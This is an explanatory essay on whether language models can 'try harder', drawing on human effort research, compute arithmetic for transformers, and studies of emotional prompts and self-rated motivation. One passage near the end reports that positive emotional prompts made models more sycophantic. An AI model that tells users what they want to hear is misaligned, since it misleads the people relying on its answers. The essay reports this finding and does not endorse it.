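# What "trying harder" could mean for a language model

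## What effort means in people, and what a language model does when it answers

A language model is a computer program that continues text. After developers train it on a very large body of writing, it can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation by continuing what the user has typed, called the prompt. Since chatbots built on these models came into wide use at the end of 2022, users have looked for ways to get better answers, including some they might use on a worker. They promise the model a tip, threaten it with a penalty, or ask it to do its best. If the answer improves, they often explain the improvement by saying that the model "tried harder".

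The explanation that someone tried harder is easy to understand when it is about a person. She did more of something to reach a goal, at some sacrifice to herself, and she could have held back. It is much less clear what would have to be true of a language model for the same explanation to apply, because "trying harder" relies on assumptions about human psychology that people rarely have to spell out when they talk about each other.

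### Pupils paid to do well on a test

School tests illustrate those assumptions. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) asked how much international mathematics rankings reflect what pupils know, and how much they reflect whether pupils care about a test that has no consequences for them. They gave 447 tenth-graders in two American high schools and 280 in three Shanghai schools a 25-minute test of 25 past questions from PISA, the OECD's assessment of 15-year-olds, which is held every three years.

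The researchers randomly chose some of the pupils, mostly by class, to receive money before the test. They gave each American pupil in this group an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and told them the money was theirs, but that they would have to return a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Pupils in Shanghai received 90 renminbi on equivalent terms. The control group took the same test without payment. Nobody heard about the money until just before the test began, so they couldn't study for it.

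The American pupils given an envelope answered between 1.36 and 1.59 more questions correctly than those without one, depending on the statistical controls. This was a gain of a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. In Shanghai the difference was about a quarter of a question, too small to distinguish from zero. Gneezy and colleagues did not assume that the American gain would carry over to the real PISA, but they estimated that if it did, the United States would have risen from 36th to about 19th in the 2012 mathematics ranking.

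To interpret this experiment, we need to distinguish capability, performance and effort. Capability is the best a pupil can do on the test when she fully uses her abilities. Performance is what she scores on the day. Effort is what she puts into the test, and it explains at least part of the gap between capability and performance. Being handed an envelope at the start of the test couldn't have taught the pupils any algebra, so their capability didn't change. Their performance rose, and the obvious remaining explanation is that they put in more effort.

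This is an inference by subtraction, since nobody measured the effort itself, and guessing could also explain the result. The test had no penalty for wrong answers, so a paid pupil could have gained a few points by filling in blanks at random on the 13 multiple-choice questions. Gneezy and colleagues therefore looked at which questions pupils attempted and how often they got them right. In the second half of the test, where unpaid American pupils had begun to leave questions out, money raised the share of questions attempted by about 10 percentage points. The success rate on attempted questions also rose, by about 4 points. Guessing alone should have lowered that rate, so the rise is hard to explain unless the pupils were also thinking more carefully.

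Money hardly changed the scores of the weakest American pupils, those whom the researchers predicted to get fewer than about 11 questions right. It raised the number of questions they attempted roughly as much as it did for everyone else, but they may not have known the material. Shanghai scores did not change on average either, probably because most pupils there were already working close to their best without pay, though boys gained an estimated 1.13 questions from the money and girls almost nothing. So we cannot tell from an unchanged score whether effort changed, and a study that measured only scores would have missed the difference between these two groups. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) later published the study under the same title, with a fourth Shanghai school, and still found the contrast between the two countries.

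### What counts as effort

Many disciplines use the word "effort" but have rarely defined it. Massin, in *Towards a Definition of Efforts*, noted that the leading encyclopedias of neuroscience, psychology, sociology, economics and philosophy had no entry for it. Part of the difficulty is that ordinary speech doesn't distinguish between how hard someone works, how long they work, and how hard the work feels.

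The first of these is intensity. A cyclist can press harder on the pedals, and a pupil can concentrate more closely on a question. Duration is separate, since a person can work gently for hours or furiously for a minute. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* treats the two as separate decisions, with people choosing how much mental effort to put into a task "and for how long". The PISA experiment gave every pupil at most 25 minutes, so a paid pupil could do better only by concentrating harder or by not giving up before the end. More effort can also take different forms. Brown University's *The Effort Puzzle* describes work by Xiamin Leng and colleagues in which larger rewards for success led people to work more efficiently, with equal weight on speed and accuracy, while larger penalties for failure made them more cautious, putting accuracy ahead of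 speed.

The feeling of exertion is the easiest of the three to mistake for effort itself. In *Efforts and their Feelings*, a survey of the philosophical and scientific theories, Bermúdez and Massin write that the feeling of an effort is no more a kind of effort than the feeling of touching a stone is a kind of stone. What the feeling consists of is still an open question. One popular family of theories holds that it registers costs, such as the value of whatever else one could be doing. *When do we experience effort?*, a paper in the journal *Synthese*, holds that it is the experience of resisting a signal such as hunger, pain, fatigue or anxiety.

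Some philosophers instead define an effort as an action that comes with an experience of effort. Bermúdez and Massin test this definition with the case of Bob, who carries a heavy bag home from the shop and begins to feel the strain only after 90 seconds. If effort requires the feeling, Bob made no effort for the first 90 seconds, which sounds odd. Defenders can reply that carrying the bag becomes an effort only once Bob feels the strain and chooses to continue anyway. Under this definition, nobody can say whether a language model makes an effort without first settling whether it has experiences. A definition based on what an agent does avoids that question.

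Three such definitions have serious support. The first defines effort as exerting a force against a resistance, as in lifting a pumpkin, although it is not obvious what the force would be in mental arithmetic. The second defines it as using a limited resource, such as energy or attention. The third, which has become popular among psychologists of mental effort, defines it as whatever mediates between an organism's capacity and its performance. With more effort, a runner who can reach 20 km/h but jogs at 10 would come closer to her limit. The PISA experiment suggests this third definition, which has the merit of making effort relative to the person, since lifting the same pumpkin takes more effort for a child than for an adult.

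Its weak point, as Bermúdez and Massin note, is the assumption that more effort brings performance closer to its ceiling, which is often false. People can work hard on a trick question and still get it wrong. Athletes can suffer from "the yips", a breakdown that starts when they try to consciously control a movement they should leave to habit. A better result is therefore evidence of effort only when other evidence supports that interpretation, as the record of attempted questions did for the American pupils.

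The theories differ, but they agree that efforts are actions aimed at a goal, which Bermúdez and Massin call the first takeaway of their survey. A cramping muscle exerts force, but we wouldn't say that its owner is making an effort. *Two Concepts of Effort* (2022) develops this idea further with "teleological effort", an active focus on doing what it takes to reach the goal. Someone making this kind of effort looks for the best way to reach the goal, which may involve less exertion. In this sense, a pupil who finds a shortcut in a problem has tried harder than one who works through the long calculation.

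### How people settle on an amount of effort

If effort serves a goal but is also a burden, we would expect people to weigh the goal against the burden. *The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) turns this expectation into a formal theory of cognitive control, the set of mechanisms that keep a person on a goal when distraction or habit pulls the other way. In the Stroop task, the standard illustration, people see the word GREEN printed in red and have to name the colour of the print. Because people read the word automatically, they need control to name the colour, and the amount of control can vary.

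In the theory a control signal has an identity (attend to the colour, ignore the word) and an intensity. For each candidate signal there is a net value:

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The state is the current situation, including the task's difficulty and the person's condition. The sum covers the possible outcomes, such as a right answer or an error, and weights the value of each by its probability under that signal. An outcome's value includes its immediate reward and the discounted value of what the person can do afterwards. The last term is the intrinsic cost of control, which rises with intensity. The person then adopts the signal with the highest EVC, which means using only as much control as the purpose requires.

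Shenhav and colleagues proposed that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex makes this calculation, but the logic does not depend on which brain region does it. Suppose the payment for each correct response goes up. Stronger control makes a correct response more likely, so the increase adds more to the expected payoff at high intensity than at low. The cost of control stays the same, so payoff minus cost now peaks at a higher intensity, and the person works harder.

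Economists have a simpler version. An agent chooses a level of effort e to maximise w(e) − c(e), where w(e) is the reward for that effort and c(e) is its cost to the agent. For example, a pupil might get one more correct answer for each unit of effort. No one is paying her, but she likes to do well, and each correct answer is worth $1 to her. Effort costs her e²/4 in dollars, so each extra unit is more tiresome than the last. An envelope like the one in the PISA experiment would add $1 to the value of each correct answer, making it $2.

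| Effort e | Cost c(e) | w(e) − c(e) at $1 per answer | w(e) − c(e) at $2 per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $1.75 |
| 2 | $1.00 | **$1.00** | $3.00 |
| 3 | $2.25 | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| 4 | $4.00 | $0.00 | **$4.00** |
| 5 | $6.25 | −$1.25 | $3.75 |

She does best to stop at 2 units of effort without the envelope and at 4 with it. In general, she adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Here a small increase in effort costs e/2 per unit and brings in b, the value of a correct answer, so she stops at e = 2b. A flat $20 for turning up would make her richer but would not change e, because it adds the same amount to every row.

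The psychological and the economic versions fit together easily. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression*, a modelling paper that builds on the work of Shenhav and colleagues, has simulated participants choose the effort f that maximises

U(f) = V_c × P(f) + V_e × (1 − P(f)) − η × f

where V_c and V_e are the values of a correct response and an error, P(f) is the participant's own estimate of the chance of being correct, and η is the price of a unit of effort. Because P is an estimate, the formula leaves room for someone who values success highly and makes little effort, since she doubts that effort would change anything. Experiments bear out that belief matters. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, showed that people invest more control when it earns more, and also when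 it has more influence on whether they get the reward.

The theory explains the weakest American pupils less well. They attempted more questions when offered money, even though they gained almost nothing from the extra attempts. Perhaps an attempt took little effort, or they overestimated their chances.

The models do not explain why mental effort is costly. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) observe in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that cost–benefit accounts assume this cost and address only whether the benefits justify it. People's behaviour shows that the cost is real. In one widely used memory task, participants watch a stream of letters and say whether each matches the one several places back. People will give up money and even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels. But theorists disagree about the source of the cost. One proposal is that the mind can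 use its shared machinery for only one demanding task at a time, so the cost of doing one task is having to forgo the others. Another ties the cost to the amount of information a person needs to revise her prior beliefs. Otto and colleagues find no consensus, so even in people, where nobody doubts that effort exists, c(e) stands for something that researchers can observe in choices but cannot yet derive from how the brain works.

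### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Unhelpful", for example, might enter the model as "un", "help" and "ful". The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires a forward pass, a run of the input through the network's layers. The layers transform the input using a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training fixed these weights, and the prompt can't change them. The input passes through the same layers whether the next token is easy or hard to predict. Each forward pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

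The program then picks one, usually by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the forward pass gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The draw produces the right city nine times in ten. The program appends the chosen token to the text, runs another forward pass on the longer text, and repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

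Together, these draws define a probability for every complete answer. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.8, and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the whole answer has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The probabilities of all the answers a model could give to a prompt make up its output distribution, and the user sees a single draw from it.

So a model's performance can vary while its capability, the prompt and the weights all stay the same. Suppose a model gets a certain problem right in 70 per cent of draws. A user asks once, gets a wrong answer, then adds the promise of a tip and gets a right one. Even if the promise had no effect, this sequence would occur in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of cases, so seeing it once is very little evidence that tips work.

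A promise to a language model also differs from the pupils' envelope because it is part of the prompt, whereas the envelope left the question paper unchanged. The layers process the promise along with the question, so it can change the probabilities just as any other added sentence can.

Many recent systems are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. These steps are called the reasoning trace, and its length is measured in tokens. Asked for 17 × 24, such a model might first write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. The program samples these steps token by token, like any other output, and each token then becomes input to every later forward pass. When the model reaches the sum, 340 and 68 are already in its input, so it only has to add them. A trace can run from a few lines to many pages, and a longer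 one means more forward passes before the answer.

Saying that a model "tried harder" can mean three things. The first is that the prompt shifted the output distribution toward better answers. The second is that the model wrote a longer reasoning trace before it answered. The third is goal-directed allocation, in which the model did more work on the task because of how much that work was expected to further a goal, weighed against its downsides.

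## The view that a model has no effort to increase

A sceptic can reject the phrase "tried harder" without choosing between those three meanings. A person who tries harder spends more of something. A language model, the sceptic points out, spends the same on a token whatever the user promises or threatens. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Effort is a variable expenditure. To try harder is to spend more of some resource that one could have held back.
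2. The cost of a forward pass does not depend on what the prompt says.
3. So no prompt can make a model work harder on a token.

The first premise is a claim about effort, so it should hold for people, who are the clearest case of effort we have. The second is a claim about engineering, which we can mostly check with simple arithmetic.

### What one token costs

Engineers count computation in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. In a dense model, every weight takes part in producing every token. Each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the network adds the product to a running total. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for computer code, shows that this makes two operations per weight. A dense model with N weights, or parameters, therefore does about 2N operations per token, or about 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters.

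Offering a tip changes the numbers that enter these multiplications, so it can change the resulting probabilities. It doesn't change how many multiplications there are, because the hardware does one multiplication whether the numbers are 3 and 7 or 3 and 0.02.

Each token takes one forward pass, so the computation for an answer is proportional to the number of tokens generated. Our 8-billion-parameter model uses 300 × 16 billion = 4.8 trillion operations to produce a 300-token answer. If it first writes a 3,000-token reasoning trace and then gives the same answer, it generates 3,300 tokens and uses 52.8 trillion operations, 11 times as many.

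These figures leave out attention, the mechanism through which the computation for each token draws on the tokens before it. The longer the text, the more there is to draw on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the cost per token with this term included:

C ≈ 2N + 2 × n_layer × n_ctx × d_model

Here n_layer is the number of layers, n_ctx is the length of the text in tokens, and d_model is the network's width, or how many numbers it uses to represent each token. If our model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which is plausible for its size, the second term adds about 262,000 × n_ctx operations per token.

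| Length of text | Weights, per token | Attention, per token | Attention relative to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 16 billion | 0.08 billion | 0.5% |
| 3,300 tokens | 16 billion | 0.87 billion | 5.4% |
| 61,000 tokens | 16 billion | 16 billion | 100% |

With attention included, generating the answer with the trace takes about 11.5 times as much computation as generating the answer alone. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a term for scoring every token in the vocabulary, but that term is the same for every prompt.

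The second premise needs a small correction, because a promise of a tip slightly increases the computation by making the prompt longer. If the promise takes up 12 tokens, running them through the layers takes about 190 billion operations, and each later token has 12 more tokens to draw on. A 12-token remark about the weather would add the same amount of computation, since the amount depends on the text's length and not on its meaning.

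Even the dependence on length is a feature of the transformer, the standard design for language models, rather than of all language models. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with xLSTMs, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. An xLSTM's total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so a late token takes no more computation than an early one. The sceptic's second premise therefore holds for an xLSTM without the correction.

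### Designs in which the cost can vary

The arithmetic above applies to dense models in which every token goes through every layer once. Some models are built differently, but only some of these differences make the amount of computation variable.

**Expert routing** mostly does not change how much computation a model does per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token through a few of them. The number is usually fixed, say 2 out of 16. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each token passes through 5 billion of them, processing a token takes about 10 billion operations, whichever experts the router selects. A changed prompt can send tokens to different experts, but this changes only which weights the model uses. The amount of computation does vary in models where the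 number of experts differs from token to token, or where some of the experts do nothing.

**Early exit** makes the amount of computation per token variable. The model can stop partway through its layers if a check indicates that the prediction is already good enough. An easy token that leaves a 36-layer model after layer 12 uses a third of the layer computation of a hard token that goes through all 36. A prompt could then change how much computation a token uses by making it easier or harder to predict. It could never raise the amount above that of an ordinary forward pass, though, because early exit only skips computation that a standard model would always do.

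A model with **looped depth** sends each token through the same block of layers several times, and the amount of computation per token can be fixed or variable. If the developer sets the number of rounds in advance, every token takes the same amount of computation, though more than the number of weights suggests. For example, four rounds through a block of 2 billion parameters take about 16 billion operations. In an adaptive version, the loop ends when some condition is met, so one token may get two rounds and the next one eight. Every round uses the same weights, so only the amount of computation varies. The adaptive version is the clearest counterexample to the second premise. It still gives no special role to incentives, because offering a tip would add rounds only if it changed whatever the stopping rule measures.

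Pause tokens are another way to add computation, and they work even in a dense model. A pause token is a symbol with no meaning that the program places before the answer. It goes through all the layers just as a word does, so ten of them add about 160 billion operations in our model without adding any words. The program ignores the model's predictions at those positions. But every layer can compute intermediate results there, which later tokens can use through attention. Models generally need training with pause tokens before they benefit from them.

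Ten tokens of written reasoning add more depth to a model's computation than ten pause tokens at the end of a prompt. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of operations from depth, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. The layers can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, so reading a prompt of any length adds the depth of a single forward pass. Pause tokens at the end of the prompt are processed in that same pass, so they add operations but no depth. Each token the model writes adds the depth of another pass, because it can build on the finished result of the last token.

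Pause tokens add positions before the next visible word, but the computation at each position is still fixed. If the developer chooses the number of pause tokens, the wording of the prompt doesn't affect it. But pause tokens complicate experiments that promise a model a tip. The words of the promise also add positions, and in principle a model could use these for extra computation regardless of what the words mean. A careful experimenter would compare the promise with a neutral sentence of the same length.

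### Mental work on a nearly constant energy budget

So the second premise is close to true for an ordinary dense transformer. The first premise is less plausible, at least if the resource is the total energy or computation that a system uses, because by that standard people would hardly make mental efforts either.

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and accounts for about 20 per cent of its energy use at rest. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the measurements and estimates that goal-directed mental work raises the brain's energy use by only about 5 per cent. Making a task harder seems to add little to that. The imaging study *Reconfiguration of functional brain networks and metabolic cost converge during task performance* suggests that most of the extra energy use comes from leaving the resting state to begin a task.

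Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, explain why the difference is so small. The brain stays active at rest. Someone who puts down a crossword starts to daydream or remember things, which uses other regions, and most neurons keep firing at some baseline rate whatever the person is doing. During a task, energy use in the regions involved may rise by as much as 50 per cent while it falls elsewhere. The few studies that measured the whole brain found anything from a rise of about 10 per cent to no significant change. In the laboratory, professional chess players did not use significantly more energy during a match than when they sat and rested, although many people believe that players burn 6,000 calories a day at tournaments.

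The size of the effect is still in dispute. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* cites animal studies in which mental tasks depleted glucose in particular brain regions, as evidence against the idea that cognitive effort uses no energy beyond the baseline. Otto and colleagues attribute about 20 per cent of the brain's energy use to processes that fluctuate with cognitive demand. That figure is compatible with a 5 per cent rise overall if much of the fluctuation comes from one region using more energy while another uses less. Either way, a person doing difficult mental arithmetic is plainly making more effort than a person daydreaming, but uses far less than twice as much energy.

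So a nearly constant total doesn't exclude effort. The first premise would be better if it said that the share of a limited resource going to the task must vary. When a pupil stops daydreaming and concentrates on a question, her brain's total energy use may barely change, but more of its activity now serves the question. With that change to the premise, the sceptic's conclusion no longer follows. A forward pass takes 16 billion operations, but that count doesn't measure what the operations accomplish. In principle, the same operations could extract more of what matters to the problem under one prompt than under another.

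The sceptic can reasonably reply that we know what the pupil gives up when she concentrates: a daydream she could have continued. To say the same of a forward pass, we would have to identify what else the operations would have been used for without the tip. We would also need a reason to call the change a redirection of work rather than a different calculation on a different input. The comparison with the brain removes an argument against effort in models, but it is not evidence that they make any.

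### How late a prediction settles

If a forward pass involves something like effort, it has to show in what happens between the layers, not in how many there are. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure it. The paper starts from the observation that some predictions form early in the network and barely change afterwards, while others keep changing almost until the last layer.

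To see this, they take the intermediate result after each layer and apply the step that normally turns the last layer's result into probabilities. This gives the prediction the model would have made if the network had ended there. They then compare it with the actual final prediction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. A token "settles" at the first layer where this divergence falls to 0.5 or below. If it settles only in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers, Chen and colleagues call it a deep-thinking token. In a network of 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio of an answer is the share of its tokens that meet this condition:

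deep-thinking ratio = (tokens that settle at layer 0.85 × L or later) ÷ (all tokens in the answer)

where L is the number of layers and 0.85 × L is rounded up.

In an answer from GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, predictions of words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers. Predictions of the answer itself, and of tokens that came after a plus or an equals sign, settled in late layers. Once the number 13 had appeared as the answer, later predictions of it began to form in earlier layers.

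Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 answers per question. For each variant and set, they sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with the groups' accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in only 2 of 32 cases. The correlation between answer length and accuracy averaged −0.594, so longer answers tended to be less accurate. Correlations across five group averages tend to be much stronger than correlations across individual answers, so these figures don't measure how well the ratio predicts whether a particular answer is right.

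A second test is more convincing. For each question, the researchers sampled 48 answers, kept the half with the highest ratio over their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote among those. This matched or slightly beat a vote among all 48 and used about half as many tokens. Because the researchers were choosing between answers to the same question, the ratio must carry some information beyond how easy the question is.

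The ratio is therefore some indication of an answer's quality. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, suggest that such measures may capture reasoning effort better than a token count does. But there are good reasons to doubt that the ratio measures effort.

A token that settles at layer 5 still goes through the other 31 layers, so it takes as much computation as a token that settles at layer 35. Late settling would take more computation in an early-exit model, but GPT-OSS-120B ran every layer for every token in these tests. The measure is better described as one of difficulty, because the result of a sum is harder to predict than the word "and". Even for people, difficulty doesn't always mean effort. Otto and colleagues give the example of a visually degraded image, which may be hard to make out without requiring much effort.

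Measuring effort by the ratio of deep-thinking tokens to all tokens can give a different result from counting the deep-thinking tokens, as two answers printed by Chen and colleagues show. GPT-OSS-120B answered the same geometry problem once correctly in 3,725 tokens, with a ratio of 19.0 per cent, and once incorrectly in 27,724 tokens, with a ratio of 13.9 per cent. That is about 710 deep-thinking tokens in the correct answer and about 3,850 in the incorrect one. If each such token were a unit of effort, the model put more than five times as much effort into the incorrect answer. That could be true, since people also work hard and fail, but then the ratio isn't the right measure of effort.

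GPT-OSS-120B has low, medium and high reasoning levels, which differ only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. At higher levels, its accuracy rose but its deep-thinking ratio fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its computation over a longer trace, so that each token needs less revision in the late layers. This is plausible, but it means that a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a lot of effort. They also caution that the ratio may not be comparable between modes of the same model.

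To separate effort from difficulty, an experimenter would have to keep the question and the weights the same, change only what is at stake, and see whether predictions of the same tokens settled later. Chen and colleagues used a neutral instruction and varied no rewards, so they didn't test whether an incentive can change anything inside a forward pass.

### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose a user adds a tip to a dense model's prompt, and the answer improves but neither the trace nor the answer gets longer. By the fixed-compute argument, the model did no more computation than before, apart from processing the few extra tokens in the prompt. More computation therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and anyone who says the model tried harder must mean something else.

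A fixed amount of computation per token does not mean a fixed total for the answer when its length can change. An answer takes roughly 2N × (tokens read + tokens written) operations, plus attention, and the prompt can affect how many tokens the model writes. After every token, there is some probability that the next one will end the output. If that probability is 1 in 300 at each step, outputs will average 300 tokens. If a different instruction lowers it to 1 in 600, they will average 600, and the operations from the weights will double from 4.8 to 9.6 trillion, although each token still takes 16 billion. Effort settings make use of this variation in length. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), an AI company's guide to its own programming assistant, describes the effort level as one more input, which leads the model to generate more or fewer tokens.

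The additional tokens also allow calculations that no single forward pass can complete. A pass through 36 layers allows at most 36 layers' worth of successive steps, so a calculation that needs more must be spread over several passes. A prompt that leads to a longer trace can therefore let the model solve problems it would otherwise fail.

The total computation a model uses for an answer can therefore vary, as the sceptic's first premise requires. But it can increase for reasons unrelated to effort. If a user asks for the answer to be repeated ten times, the model will produce about ten times as many tokens and use more than ten times as much computation, but no one would say that it had tried harder to solve the problem.

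## The view that prompts only change which answers are likely

One view holds that when a prompt improves an answer without making it longer, the prompt has only changed which answers were likely, and the model happened to draw from a better set. Extra computation doesn't explain such an improvement, and on this view effort doesn't either.

### A prompt as a condition

A language model gives each possible answer a probability that depends on the prompt, written p(answer | prompt). In its strongest form, the view is that a promise or a threat in the prompt works in the same way as any other words. It leaves the weights unchanged, and so the model's abilities too. It only changes how likely the model is to give each of the answers it could already write. Models learn from human writing, where people who are told how much something matters probably give considered replies more often than flippant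 ones. A model that predicts this writing well will therefore make considered replies more likely after such an appeal, even if nothing in the model values the outcome.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) made an early version of this point. It describes the output distribution of GPT-3 (2020) as covering the ways any person could continue a text, rather than the ways one particular person would. For example, a user who gives GPT-3 a French sentence to translate might get another French sentence back, because French sentences often follow French sentences and the prompt left that continuation open. This output doesn't show that GPT-3 can't translate or that it didn't try.

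Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They suppose that each document in the training text has a hidden "concept", such as being a short biography, which shapes what comes next. A model can then infer the concept from the prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's likeliest continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", because the text looks like a list of nationalities. With a limited number of concepts, or kinds of text, their equation becomes:

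p(answer | prompt) = Σₖ p(answer | kind k, prompt) × p(kind k | prompt)

Here p(kind k | prompt) is how likely each kind of text is after the prompt, and p(answer | kind k, prompt) is how likely the answer is within that kind. Xie and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions about the training text, enough examples in a prompt make the right concept more likely than the others. They studied lists of examples, not promises or threats, but the equation is a general rule of probability, so it applies to any prompt.

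### A better score from the same answers

Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer to a set of problems, careful and casual, and both are 300 tokens long. Careful answers appear 40 per cent of the time and are right 80 per cent of the time. Casual answers appear 60 per cent of the time and are right 50 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.32 + 0.30 = 62 per cent.

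A user now adds that the problem is very important to her career, and the share of careful answers rises to 70 per cent:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.56 + 0.15 = 71 per cent.

Accuracy has risen by 9 points, although careful answers are still right 80 per cent of the time and casual ones 50 per cent. The answers have not become longer either, so the model used no extra computation to write them. Someone who saw only the scores might still say that the model had tried harder.

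The added sentence doesn't have to be a very strong cue. The odds of a careful answer rose by a factor of 3.5, from 4:6 to 7:3. By Bayes' rule, a sentence has this effect if, in the text the model has learned to predict, it is 3.5 times as likely to come before a careful answer as before a casual one.

In this example, if the prompt changes only the mix of answers, accuracy can't rise above 80 per cent, which is what the model would score if every answer were careful. A score of 85 per cent would mean that the careful answers themselves had improved.

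### Whether an instruction only selects

The worked example assumes that careful answers are equally good whether or not the user asked for them. The equation doesn't guarantee this. The prompt also appears in p(answer | kind k, prompt), so an appeal could change what careful answers are like as well as how often they occur.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compared what a model does spontaneously with what it does when prompted. They took 20 short questions that real users had asked chatbots and drew 50 million answers to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model. They then searched the answers for seven automatically detectable features, such as profanity or a Chinese character. This gave them, for example, a large sample of answers in which the model swore without being asked to. If an instruction only selects among the answers a model would already give, then answers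 from a model told to swear should have the same distribution as that sample.

Prompting the model to swear did not reproduce the way it swore spontaneously. In one spontaneous example, the model was asked what "get sandbagged" means, and it explained the phrase and swore in passing. With a prompt chosen to bring out profanity, it answered the same question with a short burst of abuse that explained nothing. The researchers measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was about 25 for the prompted answers and about 4 for a copy of the model that they had trained on spontaneous examples. Prompting also left a large mismatch in two models with around 30 billion parameters.

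These features are much rarer than careful answers are in our example, appearing in anywhere from one in 100,000 answers to about 10 per cent, so the prompts had to change the model's output a lot. Xun and colleagues suspect that such methods change it too much, since the mismatch shrank when they blended in the original model's predictions. Raising the share of careful answers from 40 to 70 per cent might distort those answers far less.

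But even a moderate distortion could wipe out the gain. If the careful answers that follow the appeal are right only 65 per cent of the time, accuracy is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60.5 per cent, slightly lower than without the appeal, even though the model sounds careful more often.

### Emotional prompts

The example of the user's career comes from *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which started much of the interest in emotional appeals. They wrote 11 sentences based on psychological theories of motivation, including "This is very important to my career", and added them to the prompts for 45 tasks, a method they called EmotionPrompt. They tested it on six models and reported relative improvements of 8 per cent on one group of tasks and 115 per cent on the other, which came from a harder collection called BIG-Bench.

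The averages in the same paper are much less striking. When the prompt contained no worked examples, accuracy on the easier tasks rose from 51.65 to 51.98 per cent, averaged over the models and the 11 sentences. Accuracy fell for three of the six models, including GPT-4, the strongest. On BIG-Bench, where 0 means guessing and 100 means expert performance, the average rose from 10.16 to 10.61. Small gains from a score near 0 can look enormous in relative terms. Llama 2 went from 0.06 to 1.56, which is 26 times as high but only 1.5 points more.

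Li and colleagues also reported results using whichever sentence worked best on each task. These were higher, at 55.24 and 11.92, but picking the best of 11 sentences would account for some of that increase even if the sentences did nothing. If 11 scores differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. They also ran a study in which 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to open-ended tasks, and the emotional prompts improved the ratings by an average of 10.9 per cent.

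Later tests have found small effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions from six benchmarks, which included mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. In three newer models, the added sentence usually changed accuracy little, though accuracy varied more on the social questions. Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely angry" instead of "I am angry", made little further difference. These sentences expressed an emotion without saying that the answer mattered, so the study did not exactly repeat EmotionPrompt.

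Zhao and colleagues found that no single emotion helped consistently, but they got more reliable gains by training a small program to pick one for each question. This counts against the idea that emotional prompts motivate a model, because it isn't clear why disgust would be motivating for one question and happiness for the next. The result is less surprising if each emotional sentence slightly changes how the model interprets a question.

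Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, found that positive emotional prompts made answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic, meaning the model more often told users what they wanted to hear. Trying harder to get something right doesn't normally involve more flattery, but a prompt that makes the whole reply more like the writing of someone eager to please could produce all three changes.

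### Motivation ratings and what follows from them

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for taking motivation seriously. They gave 1,305 small tasks to five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Before each task, they asked the model how motivated it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they had it do the task and then asked how motivated it had been.

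The ratings were fairly consistent. When the researchers asked twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. The models tended to rate programming tasks highly and gave low ratings to repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion. When a model had to choose between two tasks, it tended to pick the one it had rated higher in a different session.

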